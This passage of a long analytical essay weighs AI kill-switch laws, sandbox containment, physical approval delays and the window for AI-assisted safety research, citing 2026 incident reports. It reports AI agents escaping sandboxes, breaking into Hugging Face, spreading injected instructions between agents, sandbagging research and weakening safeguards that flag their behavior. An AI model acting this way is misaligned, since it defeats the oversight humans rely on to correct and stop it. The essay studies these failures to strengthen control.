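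Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. A developer that failed to shut one down could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to CPO Magazine. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would instead leave control of shutdowns with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked that bill when Kennedy introduced it in September, and neither bill had become law by late that month.

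California moved faster. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to work on a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Two days later, OpenAI's automatic stop failed, which is a good reason for regular checks. The order does not mean that California already has a kill switch.

A government switch also makes stopping a system take longer. The company has to tell the government what is happening, and officials have to decide what to do and send an order back. Illinois, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety failures. For a system running at ten times human speed, that is 30 days of subjective time, which could pass before officials hear of the problem.

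The case for a government switch is stronger when a company knows about a danger and refuses to stop. A daily fine makes sense against such a company, but it would do little in a case like September's, when OpenAI wanted to stop the agent and took too long. Kennedy's approach keeps the decision close to the people who can act fastest, but it relies on a company to halt a product that may be earning it a lot of money.

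Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, compare these switches to emergency shutdown systems at refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. The comparison is encouraging because such systems are common and follow established standards. But it is much harder to define when an AI agent's behavior becomes an emergency than to say in advance which pressure is too high, as a chemical engineer usually can. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

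The cost of a shutdown makes these questions harder. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt organizations' daily work around the world. In the simplest case, stopping a system is worthwhile if the cost is less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability that the danger is real. If pausing one research assistant costs $50 and could prevent $1 million of damage, the company should pause it whenever the chance of danger is above one in 20,000. If switching off a popular service costs $100 million and could prevent $1 billion of damage, officials should want to be more than 10 percent sure that the danger is real.

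Officials would need time to become that sure, and the system would keep running while they gathered evidence. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. An agreed list of what to switch off, starting with the least disruptive steps, would help with both problems. Officials could then cut a suspect model's access to tools or the internet on fairly weak evidence, and leave the rest of the service running while they investigated whether to go further.

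## Do physical limits and AI-assisted defense favor the people in control?

People who expect containment to work often start from the fact that most of the world does not speed up when an AI system does. They add that engineers can build barriers with no flaws for an agent to find, and that defenders can run fast AI copies too. These arguments are strong for a system confined to one company's computers, but they weaken as the system gains access to more.

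### Waiting for the rest of the world

Suppose one of the research company's assistants wants a circuit board that nobody has approved. It can design the board in minutes, but the manufacturer takes ten days, the courier takes two, and someone in the mailroom then opens the box. At 50 times human speed, the assistant has 600 days of subjective time while it waits, but this doesn't make the board arrive any sooner, and the company has twelve days to notice the order.

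The delays that limit an AI system's effective speed-up are also a safeguard. Thinking can't always remove them, because an idea about the physical world is only a guess until somebody tests it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. Luuk (2026) uses this example in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, which argues that people should restrict what AI agents can do and know, rather than how intelligent they are.

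Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, defines intelligence as how often an agent's ideas pass a test, compared with other agents that have the same knowledge and computing power. Knowledge is what the agent can look up without doing experiments or breaking in anywhere. Control is the set of actions it can carry out with its tools, permissions and physical access. Each gets a score from 0 to 1, and the agent's competence is:

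*IKC* + *KC* + *C*

The first term covers discovering something new and acting on it, the second covers following known methods, and the third covers the harm or good an agent can do through access alone. An agent with *I* = 0.5, *K* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.1 scores 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.22. Doubling its intelligence raises the score to 0.26, while doubling its control raises it to 0.44.

Control matters most in the formula because it appears in every term, so much of the conclusion is built in from the start. Luuk defends giving control this role with two historical examples. Autocrats of ordinary ability have caused enormous harm because they controlled budgets and coercive institutions, and Archimedes, though brilliant, could not have discovered relativity without centuries of other people's observations.

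### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Luuk then lists what would have to happen for a superintelligent system to cause a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or it lacks some.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into enough control to cause a catastrophe.
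5. Enough knowledge and control together make it able to cause one.
6. It misuses that ability quickly.

Luuk thinks the third condition usually fails when the missing knowledge requires physical experiments, which take months or years. Institutions can make the fourth fail by requiring independent approval for critical actions. But the six conditions describe only one route to damage. An agent near human level can do damage without meeting the first condition, by using known methods or excessive access. Luuk accepts that these routes start later in the list.

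A simulation puts numbers on the argument. An agent faces a pool of ideas, of which a share *r* are useful, and it tests one at a time. Its intelligence is a number β (beta) between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random, so its chance of picking a useful idea is:

β + (1 − β)*r*

If one idea in ten is useful, an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 picks a useful one 19 percent of the time, and a superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 does so 91 percent of the time. The superintelligent agent therefore progresses about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful ideas get rarer but cannot exceed a factor of nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

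Every test also takes time, however well the agent chooses what to test. An agent that always picked the best idea finished in 9.4 units of time when a test took one unit, and in 902 when a test took 100. Luuk argues that this is a problem for anyone who expects a fast catastrophe through physical invention, because superintelligence adds little speed if the problem is easy, and the tests take too long if it is hard.

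Mandatory approvals reduced the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in the simulation's digital setting, because the same wait slows a faster agent by a larger proportion. For example, if one agent needs 10 hours of tests and another needs 90, adding 20 hours of approvals to each brings the totals to 30 and 110 hours. The faster agent then takes three times as long as before, while the slower one takes only 22 percent longer.

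The ratio between two agents doesn't protect anybody by itself, because a 20-hour wait helps only if somebody uses it to look at what the agent is doing. The simulation also leaves out the two advantages of a near-human-level system, speed and numbers. It treats thinking as taking no time, so faster thinking makes no difference. It has a single agent do all the testing, whereas thousands of copies could test many ideas at once wherever they had the equipment.

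### Routes with no waiting

Luuk concedes that these safeguards cannot stop an agent that gets around them before anyone responds and acts as soon as it gains control. This is a danger mainly where everything happens inside computers. The paper's examples are financial transfers at machine speed and changes to cloud systems that need only a login. OpenAI's agents, for example, did not have to wait for any physical delivery in the Hugging Face break-in.

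The proposed remedy is to "put physics in the loop", which means adding a delay where the digital world has none. A large transfer might need two people to approve it, or someone to turn a physical key. A persuasive agent would then have to win over several people through separate channels. Luuk expects companies to resist, because customers want agents that can do many things and approvals slow the agents down.

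Approvals also take staff. If every one of the research company's 60,000 daily jobs needed a two-minute approval, 250 people would have to work on approvals full time, and they would soon approve requests without reading them. If only one job in a hundred needs approval, three people can handle the requests. The company should therefore save approvals for the few actions it could not reverse.

Limiting intelligence would help too, since less intelligent agents took longer in every version of the simulation. Luuk answers that a weaker system could still do harm with known methods, and that it is less useful, so somebody else would build a stronger one.

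### A barrier small enough to check

Control restrictions work only if the agent cannot break them. Luuk considers the possibility that every complex system has a flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligence will find it. If that is true, restricting control is ultimately futile, and alignment is the only option left.

Speed and numbers help AI systems find existing flaws in a barrier, but they don't create new ones. Suppose programmers leave an average of one usable flaw in every 100,000 lines of code. A barrier of 10,000 lines then has about a 10 percent chance of containing any, while a system of ten million lines has about a hundred. A million copies of an AI searching the small barrier will probably find nothing, however long they look.

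Some barriers are small enough to be proved correct. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core with under 10,000 lines of code, matched its specification. The proof assumes the hardware works as described, but it gives a much stronger guarantee than testing can.

Most sandboxes are nothing like this. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes an account of a test in which the security company Trail of Bits checked whether an ordinary virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) could hold GPT 5.6-Cyber. The model got out often enough to remove "all doubt" from the tester's mind. Virtual machines have a large attack surface (the parts an attacker can interact with), and even a display adds to it.

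In a blog post, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes the security specialist Thomas Ptacek, who thought that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way with suitable software around it. He thought the escape surprised only people who had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. Green (2026) supports this view, reporting in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that when OpenAI rebuilt its overloaded service in July, it did not repair a weakness that had been public for weeks.

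Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, raises a serious objection to relying on sandboxes. Although OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, the instructions they left in a shared store of software packages changed what other agents did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green compares this to a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Here, harmful text takes over an agent, which then passes the text to the next one. The text could also spread through email and shared documents.

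A small, checked barrier can work perfectly and still let harmful text through. The engineers included the package store on purpose because agents that write software need packages. A proof can guarantee that data leaves a sandbox only through the approved opening, but not that the data is harmless to whoever reads it. Green says nobody has yet seen a self-spreading attack of this kind outside research, although OpenAI has shown that models will pass one on.

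Useful sandboxes need openings, so containment depends partly on whether agents use the ones they shouldn't. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Anthropic tested remedies that included describing the sandbox and its rules, checking actions before they ran and giving the model a way to report weaknesses. These remedies reduced the rate by up to 96 percent. If a cut that large applied to a rate of one in three, about one run in 75 would still reach outside. The test situations were unusually tempting, but a company with 60,000 runs a day will have some like them.

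Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the two sides. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved research problem. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their middle position seems the fairest reading of the evidence. Engineers can build a very good barrier around a system that does little, but nobody has built one around a system that reads and writes for thousands of colleagues.

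### Barriers that nobody is watching

If nobody notices when a barrier breaks, even a good one only delays a loss of control. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people cannot contain what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do.

Suppose an agent has to get through three barriers, and staff have a 90 percent chance of noticing each breach before it gets through the next one. Its chance of getting through all three before staff notice is one in a hundred. Without detection, it would get through as soon as it had found a flaw in each barrier, and a faster agent would find them sooner. Even with detection, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one unnoticed success, but staff would notice and stop most attempts and could repair the flaws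 they exposed.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. It also found that companies had no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. A clear threshold might have helped OpenAI in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent posting to the message board but, by Green's account, did nothing.

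One attempt to set such thresholds is a scale on which Level 5 means that control has fundamentally broken down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rates the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2, which covers isolated or sporadic cases. But people can only rate incidents they know about, and Anthropic didn't find a break-in from April until it searched its records in July.

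Kapoor and Narayanan find it reassuring that rogue agents attracted wide attention while they were still bad at hiding their tracks. That is reassuring about agents in 2026, but agents that hide better would weaken every defense that depends on noticing them, including the delays in the first argument.

### Fast copies on the defenders' side

Hugging Face used AI to detect the July break-in and to investigate it. According to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*, an automatic system flagged unusual activity, and AI agents then reviewed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours instead of days. One person spending a minute on each action would have needed about 35 working days.

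The investigation nearly stalled because safeguards on leading commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyze its records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen logins in the records from leaving the company. Defenders who want such help in an emergency need to have a model ready beforehand.

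AI let Hugging Face catch up with the attackers, but they had already been inside its systems for about two days. In October, defenders had a chance to act first. Researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, and reported two critical flaws. PHP released emergency patches on October 21 (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, October 2026).

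Word of the flaws leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

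The PHP case is encouraging because the people who found the flaws reported them, and one repair could protect everybody who installed it. It is weaker evidence that defenders can outpace attackers, because the defenders had a head start and some of them gained time by partly closing their own sites.

### When equal speed helps the attacker

Suppose attackers need 30 days of thinking to turn news of a software flaw into a working attack, and a hospital needs ten days to install the repair. The hospital spends one of those days thinking and the other nine testing the repair and waiting for a quiet night to restart its computers. It finishes 20 days before the attack is ready. If both sides get AI that thinks 50 times faster, the attackers need about 14 hours, but the hospital still needs just over nine days, so it is exposed for more than eight days.

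Equal speed therefore helps the side that spends less time waiting, which across the internet is often the attacker. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the dual use gap*, points out that an attack can be repeated against many weak targets, while a defense has to work in each messy environment. Large companies may get good AI defenders long before small firms and the volunteers who maintain old software do.

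*Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, from the analyst firm Futurum, argues that attackers can also check their work more easily. An attacker can tell whether a break-in worked, but a defending agent that finds no flaws may still have missed one.

Inside one company's network, the advantage shifts to the defender. The company owns the machines, so it can install a repair the same afternoon without asking permission. It has the source code and the logs, and it can search for flaws before the assistants run. It can also switch off any assistants that attack, whereas a hospital cannot switch off a criminal gang abroad. If the software stays the same, each repair leaves fewer flaws to find, but companies whose assistants write new code every day lose some of this benefit.

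Nobody knows whether AI favors attackers or defenders across the internet as a whole. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 likely effects and concludes that no single answer covers them all. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the possible changes as significant and hard to measure.

### Defenders that nobody can fully trust

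All this assumes that the defending AI is on the company's side. A defender needs administrator access to repair systems quickly, so an untrustworthy one would be more dangerous than an ordinary intruder. Using it only for advice is safer, but then people have to make the repairs, which slows the defense to human speed.

The company can partly avoid this problem by choosing work it can check. If an untrusted AI reports a flaw, an engineer can confirm that the flaw is real, so the report is useful whatever the AI's motives. A report of no flaws is much less useful, since the AI may have hidden one. Engineers can test for this by planting flaws. If the AI can't tell which flaws were planted, it risks being caught when it hides one.

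An AI defender can also fail without having a harmful goal. AI Now Institute researchers showed that attackers could turn AI agents against the people using them to check outside code. Willison describes another failure, which security researcher Johann Rehberger found in Anthropic's auto mode, a feature that checks an agent's actions before they run. Auto mode let a harmful program start. In a few runs, Claude then detected the problem and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the command.

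A defending AI that can only block things is therefore not perfectly safe either, but it is much safer than one that can change things. A company can reduce the danger further by keeping a separate way to switch everything off that no AI can block.

### What changes with wider access

Companies rarely keep a useful agent confined. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

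Wide access also makes misuse harder to recognize. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes an agent that gathers data, logins and influence through steps that are each permitted. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a booking agent whose rules limited which system it could contact but not whose reservations it could act on. Even when an agent is sandboxed, someone still has to decide what it may do in the systems it can reach.

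For an AI research assistant confined to the company's own computers, isolation is the strongest of the three arguments, as long as the barrier is small and somebody watches it. Equal speed also favors the company there. Outside delays protect the company well against anything that needs a laboratory or a factory, but hardly at all against a search for flaws in the sandbox.

The isolation argument is the first to fail when the company gives the assistant access to email, cloud systems and other companies' services, because the assistant is then no longer isolated. The argument from fast defenders then depends on which organizations the assistant reaches, since some may have much slower defenses than the company's. Physical delays still protect laboratories and factories, but money and data can move in seconds. If the company lets its assistants handle either, it has to add a delay, for example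 by making a second person approve each large transfer.

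## What could temporary control achieve, and how long could it last?

Temporary control can be worthwhile, even if it is sure to fail eventually, if people finish something important before it does. AI systems near human level could do much of the research needed to make later systems trustworthy, and people may be able to control them while they do it. How much of this research they could finish depends on how quickly AI improves. Progress sped up in 2026, apparently because AI was helping with AI research.

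### The case for temporary control

The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems become useful for safety research before they become too capable to control.
2. People can check the systems' research well enough to rely on it.
3. The research produces a lasting solution before the controls fail.

A lasting solution keeps working without the controls. It could be a way to train systems that deserve trust, or a reliable test of whether a system deserves it. It need not work for every future system, because if it gives people a somewhat more capable system that they can rightly trust, that system can help them with the next one.

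Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies would be by far the largest research staff in history, though they are usually seen as a reason for alarm. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he warns of a "population explosion" of human-level systems that outpaces people's ability to make decisions. He calls for alignment research, standards and monitoring for dangerous abilities, AI companies that put safety first, and security against theft. A theft could end temporary control on its first day, because a stolen copy, like an escaped one, runs without its developer's restrictions.

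In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the other, they help make AI safer, so people can safely use more capable systems for further safety work. Carlsmith wants people to use the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop. He thinks the best time to do this is the "sweet spot", when systems can already help a great deal with safety but cannot yet overpower people who take precautions. If fast AI labor speeds up safety research much less than capability research, and nobody holds capability research back, he expects disaster unless making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy.

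In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Google DeepMind's Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) likewise do not see control as a "permanent safety strategy", but they hope it will make systems at or moderately above human level safe to use for alignment research.

### Eighteen months, or six

A simple model shows how long the sweet spot might last. Suppose the research company's assistants have just become useful for safety research, and its controls will hold until the assistants are eight times as capable, which is three doublings away. If capability doubles every six months, the sweet spot lasts 18 months. If AI triples the pace of progress, capability doubles every two months and the sweet spot lasts only six months.

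In general, let *d* be the normal doubling time, *k* the multiple of the useful level at which the controls fail, and *a* the factor by which AI speeds up progress. The window is then:

*d* × log₂(*k*) / *a*

| Controls hold until capability is | Window at normal pace | At twice the pace | At three times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the useful level | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
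| 8 times | 18 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 16 times | 24 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 64 times | 36 months | 18 months | 12 months |

Each doubling of the capability that controls can withstand lengthens the window by only six months at the normal pace and two months at the triple pace. The company meant to rely on its controls for two years. They would therefore have to withstand up to 16 times the useful level of capability at the normal pace, and up to 4,096 times at the triple pace, which no engineer could promise.

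In practice, the speed-up would probably build gradually. If progress runs at the normal pace for the first doubling, twice that pace for the second and four times for the third, the doublings take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The controls then last 10.5 months in total. The company has only its least capable assistants for more than half of that time, and gets the best ones just before the controls fail.

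Nobody can measure capability precisely enough to give "eight times" an exact meaning. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* accepts a single number for capability in a toy model, but points out that an AI's safety also depends on many other things. For example, the company could shorten the window in which control works overnight by giving the assistants access to its cloud accounts.

### When faster safety research makes up for it

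AI shortens the window by speeding up capability research, but it also speeds up safety research. Suppose it triples the pace of capability research, so that an 18-month window shrinks to six months. If it also triples the pace of safety research, the company still gets 18 months' worth of safety research done. If it only doubles that pace, the company gets 12 months' worth, a third less than without AI. If it increases the pace fivefold, the company gets 30 months' worth, two-thirds more than without AI.

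It is hard to say whether AI will speed up capability research or safety research more. Capability research has an advantage because it usually has a score to improve, and agents do much better when a machine can check their answers. But safety teams tend to be smaller, so a thousand extra assistants would make a larger difference to them.

A further problem is that AI can't shorten time spent waiting. Suppose the company's lasting solution would take 12 months without AI, and that three of those months are spent waiting, for example for outside experts to review a method or for a new system's faults to appear in use. At the normal pace, the solution fits into the 18-month window. To fit it into six months, AI has to do the other nine months of work in three, a threefold speed-up. If five of the 12 months are waiting, AI has to do seven months of work in one. If six or more are waiting, the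 solution can't be finished in six months, however fast AI works.

Capability research also involves waiting, since large training runs take months, which is one reason to expect a twofold or threefold speed-up rather than a fiftyfold one. The company should therefore start the slowest parts of its safety research first, ideally before the assistants are ready to help.

### The pace in 2026

OpenAI's figures show that its agents are quickly becoming useful to researchers. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent over the same period.

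A success rate that doubles in seven months does not show that capability doubles in about six, because the two measure different things. The success rate cannot double twice more without passing 100 percent. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. The agents are still clearly useful. Asked a hypothetical question in a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of the team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents.

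*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the speed-up, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

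If the pace doubles, the model's 18-month window shrinks to nine months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts METR's uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which gives a window of six to 14 months. The tripling in the model is therefore at the fast end of METR's range for 2026. When METR included AI models from other companies, its estimate fell to 1.4 times, which gives a window of about 13 months. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

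Outsiders cannot easily check these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The result also surprised people who follow the field closely. Greenblatt, whose thought experiment about the slow corporation suggested large gains from full automation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

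OpenAI also counted 77 percent more work on safety and alignment in September than in January, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracked. It attributed the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. But it wrote in September that "we cannot assume" that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

### Useful, and still limited

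The plan depends on a period when AI systems are already useful but not yet too dangerous. Two METR reviews from 2026 suggest that such a period existed, at least through July.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down.

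METR expected this robustness to increase substantially over the following months. The July break-in fits that forecast, because Hugging Face needed about two days to shut the agents out.

The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. In return, each company could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The report is therefore better evidence of what METR found than of what it might have found with more independence.

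In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk. Anthropic had just raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior would very likely have been noticed. According to the report, Anthropic's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

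Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

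This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication or redacted it, but did neither.

If METR is right, the most important protection in 2026 was the models' limited capability, which AI companies were working hard to increase. That protection disappears when somebody trains a better model, whereas a monitor gets no worse, although it may no longer be good enough. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

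If AI abilities stay uneven, systems may also become hard to contain before they have the judgment to do good safety research on their own. Agents broke into real companies in the same year that they failed at open-ended research. The company can partly get around this by leaving the judgment to its staff. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and much safety work, such as building monitors and running tests, is mainly engineering.

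### Research that is plausible but wrong

The time spent checking the assistants' work limits how much the company gains from them. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and the researcher has to check every result. In March, when the assistants succeeded 23 percent of the time, they saved an average of 41 minutes a task before checking, so the researcher gained only if a check took less time than that. In October, with a 46 percent success rate, the saving before checking was 83 minutes. If a check takes half an hour, the net saving more than quadrupled, from 11 minutes a task to 53.

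Many safety results would take far longer than 83 minutes to check. For example, an assistant might write a persuasive argument that a training method will keep a much more capable system honest. That system doesn't exist yet, so the company can't test the method on it, and the company doesn't want to build the system before knowing whether the method works.

Even good reviewers will approve a lot of bad research if most of what they see is bad. Suppose one in ten of the assistants' proposed safety methods works, and the reviewers approve 90 percent of those that work and 10 percent of those that don't. From 1,000 proposals, they approve 90 working methods and 90 useless ones. With ten times as many assistants, both numbers would be ten times as large. A second review of the same quality would leave 81 working methods and nine useless ones if its mistakes were independent of the first review's,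 but they probably wouldn't be if the reviewers were copies of one model.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* separates experiments from conceptual work, such as reasoning about how a system will behave in situations nobody can yet test. Experiments are easier to check because other researchers can repeat them. Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating experiments, and thinks the automated experiments could then help people learn to judge the conceptual work.

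An assistant could also deliberately do somewhat worse research across many tasks, so that no single result looks suspicious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* calls this "diffuse sandbagging". Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from it, at least if the underlying misalignment were already known or appeared only in certain situations. As with planted software flaws, the company can test for it by mixing in problems that its staff have already solved.

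EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. A company that lets AI assistants improve its safeguards should expect some of the changes to make the safeguards worse, so it should keep at least one that the assistants cannot edit.

### Does control target the wrong failure?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks honest mistakes are a larger danger than scheming. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth argues that the first systems able to transform research will probably not be the ones that destroy humanity. Instead, their developers will ask them how to align a superintelligence, get an answer that looks right but isn't, and then build the superintelligence. Controls designed to catch a scheming AI would not detect this problem, because the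 earlier systems never try to escape or deceive anyone.

How much this matters depends on the size of the two dangers. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose there is a 10 percent chance that deliberate sabotage ruins the company's plan and, independently, a 50 percent chance that mistaken research does. The plan then has a 45 percent chance of success. Halving the danger from sabotage through better controls raises that to 47.5 percent, while halving the danger from mistakes through better checking raises it to 67.5 percent. If sabotage were the 50 percent danger and mistakes the 10 percent one, better controls would help more.

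Defenders of control can reply that its purpose is to make it safe for AI systems to do some of the alignment research, not to produce that research itself. Without controls, a company would have to choose between trusting its assistants completely and not using them at all. Some of the methods also catch honest mistakes. For example, a company can plant known errors in its assistants' work to learn how many its reviewers miss, and this works whether or not the assistants' own errors are deliberate.

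Wentworth's objection is strong against a company that puts great effort into containing its assistants and assumes that their research will be right. It is much weaker if the company puts as much effort into checking the research. The objection also suggests that the window model is optimistic, because the model counts months of research and not all of that research will be correct. If half of what the reviewers approve is useless, six months at triple speed may produce only nine months' worth of real progress.

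### A quiet record

Early success can make people too confident. At two and four times the useful level, controls that will fail at eight times that level have the same clean record as controls that will never fail. The company could run its assistants for a year without an incident, relax the restrictions because they seem unnecessary, and a month later have an incident that the restrictions would have prevented.

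A clean record may also be incomplete. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But an early version of the model had already broken into outside systems in January, during a test that the record of public use didn't cover, and nobody knew until August.

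Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed that case because it left out some transcripts that the company wrongly believed had no internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial stage flagged. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. A search on that scale is much better evidence than a lack of complaints, though it relies on one Claude model to recognize another's misbehavior.

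People do not always become complacent. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Karnofsky co-wrote, rated the risk from that summer's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Ten months later, Anthropic rated the risk from its newer models higher.

A United Nations panel rightly concluded that people's success in stopping the July incident offers no assurance that they can keep control of more capable systems (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). To learn how close its controls are to failing, a company has to try to defeat them, preferably with an attacker stronger than the assistants it currently runs. METR's Frontier Risk Report drew on one such exercise, which began with a staff member at Anthropic.

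### Buying time by slowing down

A company can also make temporary control last longer by slowing the AI progress that would end it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls this capability restraint and treats it as one of three things that make advanced AI safer to develop, along with safety progress and good risk evaluation.

Suppose 4,500 of the research company's 5,000 assistants work on capability and 500 on safety. The company then moves 2,000 from capability to safety, so that each group has 2,500. If research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers (the λ = 0.5 case from earlier), capability research slows to about 75 percent of its former pace and the window becomes a third longer. Safety research runs about 2.2 times as fast. Over the whole window, the company gets three times as much safety research without pausing capability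 research. The calculation ignores human researchers and limits on computing, but it shows why a modest shift can greatly increase safety research when safety starts with few researchers.

Each day that training is paused adds a day to the window, as long as safety research continues. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted about 25 days in total. If they had stopped all progress in capability, they would have lengthened an 18-month window by less than 5 percent and a six-month window by about 14 percent.

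In August, OpenAI restricted its most capable model, Astra, to more secure research systems, and in the following week the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. Restricting one model may still be worthwhile if that model is the dangerous one, but it slows the company's research as a whole much less than it seems to.

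The effect of a pause also depends on what the company pauses. If it stops training new models, its existing assistants can keep working on safety. But if it stops using its best assistants because they are dangerous, their safety research stops too, so the company gains time but has fewer capable workers to use it.

### Who slows down first?

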